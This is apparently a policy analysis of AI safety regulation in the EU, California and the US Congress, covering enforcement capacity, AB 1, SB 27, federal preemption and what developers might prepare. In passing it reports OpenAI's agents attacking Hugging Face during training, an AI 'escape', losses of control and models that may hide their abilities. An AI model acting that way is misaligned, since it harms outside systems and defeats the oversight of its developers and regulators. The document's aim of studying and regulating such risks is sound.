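Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion would lose €100 million in sales if it delayed a new model by a month to run a safety test. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, or 3% of its turnover. If the company cared only about money and expected any fine to be the maximum, it would run the test when the chance of a fine exceeded about 8% (€100 million ÷ €1.2 billion). Even a certain penalty of $1 million would not change its decision.

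This calculation overstates the effect of the EU's fines, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. It also leaves out other consequences in both the EU and the states. A court case can make internal messages public and alarm customers or investors, which may be the main way the state laws deter developers. In the EU, losing the right to sell a model might cost a large developer more than the fine. But a company can consider a $1 million penalty before it breaks the law and treat it as a minor expense. If the states want the penalty itself to deter the largest developers, they will have to tie it to revenue or the cost of training.

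### Staff and the AI Omnibus

Even a high maximum fine deters little if the regulator rarely finds violations. Stan reported just before the powers took effect that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff. Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe similarly reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

Pour Demain, an organisation that campaigns for stronger AI rules, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will be above the systemic-risk threshold by the end of 2028. With 36 staff, each person would have to cover about three to eight models, compared with at most two if there were 160 staff. Many of these models will be versions of one another and need little separate work, but a single evaluation with full access could take a whole team weeks.

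The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announces channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could save the Office a good deal of searching, but someone still has to read and check the reports.

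*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement. In November, Pour Demain, two other organisations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament published an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training computation and test results. Checking such claims seems a better use of new staff than sending more requests, because developers' written answers are also self-reported.

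The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, also puts the AI Office in charge of AI products whose provider developed the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office now handles the violation if OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine. But if a small company builds a CV-sorting tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model.

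Having one regulator for the model and the product makes sense when the same company provides both. Otherwise, officials in 27 countries would question OpenAI about the same chatbot. But the Office's new duties include enforcing the Act's transparency rules and bans for these products, and its model evaluators could easily end up competing with this work for staff and money. The maximum fine for a banned practice, €35 million or 7% of turnover, is also higher than for a violation of the rules for models.

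The Omnibus also delayed the rules for high-risk AI. They will apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The Council of the European Union attributes the changes partly to a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected". The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, so the delay helps companies that build and use high-risk systems but does little for the AI Office at present. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent have applied since 2 December 2026.

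### Lessons from the Digital Services Act

The Commission has enforced similar rules before. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms have had to assess and reduce the risks of their services since August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, and it later opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It imposed no fines in the first year. Lawfare argues that the early cases still changed behaviour, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw that the Commission was willing to investigate them.

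The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. If it opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 and took as long, it would decide in December 2028. The developer would probably have replaced the models in question several times by then.

Commitments from companies have worked faster. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case over a TikTok app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made this commitment binding 105 days after opening the case. A similar agreement with an AI developer could take effect while the model concerned was still in use, and could require the developer to monitor models' reasoning during tests or keep test systems off the internet.

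The comparison is limited because the platform team could draw on a larger staff and years of experience in competition law, and because a rewards programme is easier to understand than a model that may hide its abilities. Removing the programme was also enough to show that TikTok had kept its promise. The AI Office would need people who could test the new safeguards themselves to check that an AI developer had reduced the risk of another escape.

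## Preparing for stricter rules and a possible federal law

A developer's duties will change several times before 2029 even if legislators pass nothing new. Parts of the existing laws have not yet taken effect, and some thresholds can change without a new statute. California and Congress are also considering much stricter rules, but as of early December 2026 these are only proposals, and their details may change.

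### Changes already in the laws

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the lists of required documentation by delegated act. Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers, and to report on the whole Act a year later.

The Code of Practice may not last that long. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage revisions as technical standards emerge, and under Article 53, developers can rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer should therefore record which duty in the Act each of its procedures serves. If it links them only to measures in the Code, it will have to redo that work when the standard is published.

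The California Department of Technology will advise each year on SB 53's definitions, starting in 2027. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the advice should reflect technological developments. The advice may come too late to influence the next change, because a bill now before the legislature would rewrite the main definitions.

| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's law and the first Illinois duties begin; California's first yearly reports are due | Enacted |
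| 1 April 2027 | California limits computing power for AI research | Proposed in SB 27 |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the EU market before August 2025 must comply | Enacted |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois framework and audit duties begin; California's criteria for verification organisations are due | Enacted |
| 1 October 2028 | Outsiders start verifying developers' reports on computing power | Proposed in SB 27 |
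| 1 January 2029 | California's registry of AI auditors is due | Enacted |

### California's November report

After the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The state published their 85-page report on 18 November. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state should also be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

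The report also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, explains that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Baseline standards would change everyday practice more, because developers now set their own.

Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has called the report "a starting point that I will build on". *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom also planned an executive order to let state agencies start their administrative work before any bill passes. Newsom would prefer the legislature to act in a special session, which Becerra would probably call, so that the new laws could take effect at once.

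### AB 1

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the bill as lowering the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and adding recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks that developers must manage.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would place the heaviest duties on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This spending test would replace the revenue test, so well-funded start-ups with few sales could no longer avoid those duties.

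The example model from the earlier sections, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would become a frontier model. Its 12.5 million chip-hours of training would cost $25 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The developer would pass $100 million if it also spent more than $75 million on failed runs, experiments and other eligible research costs, which is quite likely for a company working at this scale.

**Assessment before internal use.** AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before release. For example, a company would need to finish an assessment before its own engineers used the model to write code. The EU Code allows developers to wait until the model goes on the market to complete the first full assessment.

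The effect of a duty tied to internal use depends on when that use begins. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in training and testing, so a duty that starts when staff begin using a model in their work might have come too late. The legislature could require an earlier assessment, before a developer runs a model as an agent with tools, even in a test.

The state would assign outside evaluators to work inside large developers as **embedded evaluators**. A developer could not choose its evaluator or withdraw access after a critical report, both of which Anthropic could do with METR.

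Evaluators who spend years inside a company may still come to adopt its point of view. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, limits how long each one stays at a site. California could do the same, but so few people are qualified that it might have to rotate them among a handful of competing companies, which would make strict confidentiality rules as important as rotation.

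**Incident reports.** AB 1 would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report one, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. If the 24 hours had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, the report would have been due on 21 July, the day OpenAI made the link public. To meet a one-hour deadline, a developer would need someone on call at all times with authority to file a report without committee approval and before the facts are complete.

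**Emergency orders.** The Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the orders could also suspend a model's training, use or release. Under SB 53, the state can only seek penalties, which do little while an attack is under way.

A mistaken order could also do damage, since hospitals and other businesses may depend on the model. The office is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and it would need technical staff who could tell a real emergency from logs that only look alarming. Even a correct order would have little effect on a model whose weights the developer had already published.

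Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of the bill, and the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, is a co-author. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects it to pass in roughly its present form, though he says it has technical problems to fix. The legislature starts its main work on 4 January 2027.

### SB 27 and the pace of AI research

While AB 1 would check how developers manage risk, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how fast the largest ones can advance. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on the same day as AB 1. It would apply to any "very large frontier developer", meaning one that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

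*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main limits, both of which would start on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier AI research and development, including training and experiments. The second would impose a waiting period after any change to a frontier model's weights. During that period, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research.

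The bill does not yet give a percentage for the cap or a length for the waiting period. Suppose they were 40% and 90 days, and a developer used 60 units of computing power for research and 40 for everything else. With the other uses unchanged, it would have to cut research to about 27 units:

27 ÷ (27 + 40) ≈ 40%

The company could also keep all 60 units of research by expanding its other uses to 90, for example by serving more customers. The cap therefore slows a company with flat sales much more than one with fast-growing sales, which may explain some of the doubts about it. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a well-known AI commentator, thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about caps on a share of computing power.

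Under the waiting period, a developer could use a model whose weights last changed on 1 May for its own AI research from 30 July. If the developer updated the weights on 15 July, the date would move to 13 October. Customers could use the model throughout. Lifland and colleagues point out that start-ups could do AI research with it in the meantime, and worry that the results would reach the developer.

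They are more concerned about smaller models. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but more efficient methods may already let a new model below that threshold outperform a larger one that is several months old. The "student" model described earlier, at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would be exempt, and a developer could immediately use such a model to do research.

Large developers would also publish monthly reports covering their models' abilities, their computing use, and staff surveys on how much AI helps with the work. But independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues add that the regulator could not audit the figures itself during that time, and that developers could choose the counting method that made their research share look smallest.

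These critics support the bill. They want to slow AI development and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their list of loopholes is more persuasive than their hope that the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year. Removing the exemption for smaller models and starting verification at the same time as the cap could close the loopholes.

SB 27 would also let the Office of Emergency Services set further limits from July 2027, including a minimum share of computing power for safety work. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. This would let the state correct a badly set cap quickly, but a developer planning a year-long training programme would not know how much computing power it could use by the end of the programme.

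The April date is ambitious because bills from an ordinary session in California normally take effect the following January. To start in April, SB 27 would need either a two-thirds vote in each house to treat it as urgent or a special session.

Other bills go further. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills that day, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. Developers should not assume that all of these bills will become law.

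### The federal proposals

Congress could replace much of the states' AI regulation with a national law. In 2025 it considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's main spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Later proposals would limit state regulation in exchange for federal duties on developers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer that broke the rules for a year could owe up to $365 million, whereas California's SB 53 sets penalties of $1 million per violation.

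In exchange, the draft would preempt, or displace, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. State laws on the use or deployment of AI would remain in force. According to a document from Trahan's office, California's law on training-data summaries would no longer apply, and the three states' frontier AI laws would be "federalized". State attorneys general, including California's, could still enforce the new standards.

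The line between development and use would be hard to draw. SB 27's limits on research and AB 1's power to suspend training clearly concern development. An order to stop selling a dangerous model looks more like a rule about deployment. A developer might have to go to court to find out which parts of a California law still applied to it.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* calls the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but notes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. No one has introduced the full draft in Congress, but in July its two main sponsors introduced a narrower bill that grew out of it, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

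*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill with tiered requirements. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold officials could change by rule. Large developers would publish frameworks and report incidents, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. The very largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. The department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a vague framework would no longer satisfy the law.

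| Feature | SB 53 today | AB 1 | SB 27 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, adjustable by rule |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Revenue above $500 million | Frontier research spending above $100 million a year | Frontier research spending above $1 billion a year | The very largest developers |
| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state | Verification of monthly reports from October 2028 | Licensed verification organisations |

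### Executive orders and the 2026 elections

The president cannot override state laws by executive order, so a developer must still obey a state AI law unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. In December 2025, Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. Another order, signed days before the June draft came out, set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews add no legal duties for developers, but their results may be useful evidence for state and EU regulators.

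Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. Unless H.R. 9925 passes before the new Congress begins on 3 January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

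The result makes a weak federal law that overrides the states less likely, because Democrats can demand stricter duties in return for preemption. Preemption is still possible, since Trahan, a Democrat, helped write the June draft. If the two parties cannot agree, the states will keep setting the rules. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White describes Congress as seemingly unable to compromise on those rules.

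### Five views of where the rules should go

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still see disclosure as the right first step, because it produces the evidence regulators need to write better laws. But they say California should not stop at SB 53 and needs stronger outside assessment.

The first year supports part of this argument. Officials learned from published frameworks and risk reports, but the evidence that led to AB 1 came largely from voluntary disclosures, because the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable. If lawmakers are to use evidence to decide the next step, the law has to make sure the state receives it.

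Supporters of AB 1 argue that outside oversight should be mandatory because developers now face too much competition to police themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch of SB 27 that companies were largely neglecting basic safety practices because they feared falling behind. A duty on every large developer removes that fear, at least among the companies it covers. This seems the most convincing reason to go beyond disclosure, though the main weakness of mandatory oversight is that there are too few evaluators.

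**One national standard.** A model's risks cross state borders, and the federal government has classified knowledge and national laboratories that no state can match. A single federal law would also save developers from arguing with several regulators about the same model. Obernolte presents the June draft as a clear framework that would protect people and promote innovation.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turns a floor under state laws into a ceiling. Three years is a long time to stop states from responding to new dangers. The California experts who reported in 2025 proposed a fairer test when they supported leaving room for federal action that gives consumers "a comparable degree of protection", in a passage quoted by Government Technology. By that test, the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements and licensed verifiers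 could justify displacing SB 53, but would be harder to defend as a replacement for AB 1 if California passes it. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The states may create a de facto standard by copying one another's laws, making a federal law less urgent. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that she might bring it closer to California's law, which would help answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws. She did, so one framework now covers most of the core duties in all three states.

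AB 1 would test this arrangement. Its computing threshold would be a tenth of New York's, and its main reporting deadline would be a third as long. A developer can follow the stricter rule everywhere if the rules differ only in degree, as with deadlines, but not if two states demand different things, such as an evaluator assigned by California and an auditor the developer chooses for Illinois. The developer would then have to pay for both unless Illinois accepted the Californian evaluator's work.

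Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Stronger defences help against any attacker, including one using a stolen model or a model from a developer not covered by any of these laws. The Hugging Face attack offers some support for their argument, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

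But defenders need to know what to prepare for, and developers often see a new danger first. Hugging Face could have protected itself earlier if OpenAI had shared its warning signs from May. Resilience also offers little protection against a model that escapes human control entirely. The need for resilience is best seen as a reason to share incident reports with those who can fix the weaknesses they reveal, and to spend public money on defence as well as on supervising developers.

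### Do stricter rules entrench large firms?

Critics often say that safety rules protect large AI companies from competition because smaller ones can't afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that the main restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is largely right for SB 27, under which a company that spends $900 million a year on frontier research would face neither the cap nor the waiting period, while its biggest rivals would face both.

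The answer is weaker for AB 1. If compliance cost every large frontier developer $5 million a year, that would be 4.5% of the research budget of a company spending $110 million, but only 0.05% for one spending $10 billion. The cost would be noticeable for a company just above the threshold, and one just below might limit its spending to stay there. California could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties and charging for evaluators in proportion to a developer's spending.

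Some OpenAI employees back both bills, and the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 after opposing it. Their support could reflect real worry about the risks or a belief that the rules will hurt competitors more. The text of a rule is better evidence of which firms it favours than the motives of its supporters. Fixed costs and a limited supply of licensed auditors tend to favour established firms, while thresholds based on spending and duties that grow with a company's size tend to protect newcomers.

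### What to prepare now

The table below is for a developer that sells in the EU and is large enough to fall under all the American laws and proposals. It assumes each bill passes roughly as introduced. "Partly" means the work would help but would not meet a specific duty.

| Preparation | Current laws continue | AB 1 passes | SB 27 passes | Federal law displaces state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
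| Records of training computation for every large model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A framework with commitments that outsiders can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An incident log and staff who can file a report within 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete test records, stored for outside reviewers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A full risk assessment before internal use | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
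| A rehearsed way to halt training or withdraw a model | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Offices, accounts and security checks for state evaluators | No | Yes | No | No |
| Measurement of computing power by purpose | No | No | Yes | No |
| Controls that keep new models out of AI research for a set time | No | No | Yes | No |
| A contract with a federally licensed verifier | No | No | No | Yes |

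The first four preparations are worth making now. They would still be useful if Congress overrode the state laws, because the EU's rules would still apply and the federal proposals require similar frameworks and reports. SB 27 and AB 1 would also leave a developer's existing duties in place.

Safety alone is a strong reason to assess models before internal use and to rehearse a shutdown. OpenAI's agents did their damage before any release. A developer that has never practised stopping a training run may be unable to do so without losing the logs it needs to explain what happened.

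For the last four, a developer can compare the cost of starting early with the cost of rushing later. Suppose a system for measuring how much computing power it uses for each purpose would cost $300,000 to set up now, or $2 million to set up in a hurry after SB 27 passed. Starting now would be cheaper on average if the bill had more than a 15% chance of passing ($300,000 ÷ $2 million). The developer should wait to sign a contract with a federal verifier, since no licensed verifiers exist and Congress has not decided what they would check.

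Companies with small revenues and large research budgets have the most to lose by waiting. If AB 1 passes, they might have only a few months to write a framework, prepare for state evaluators and hire the people to do the work.
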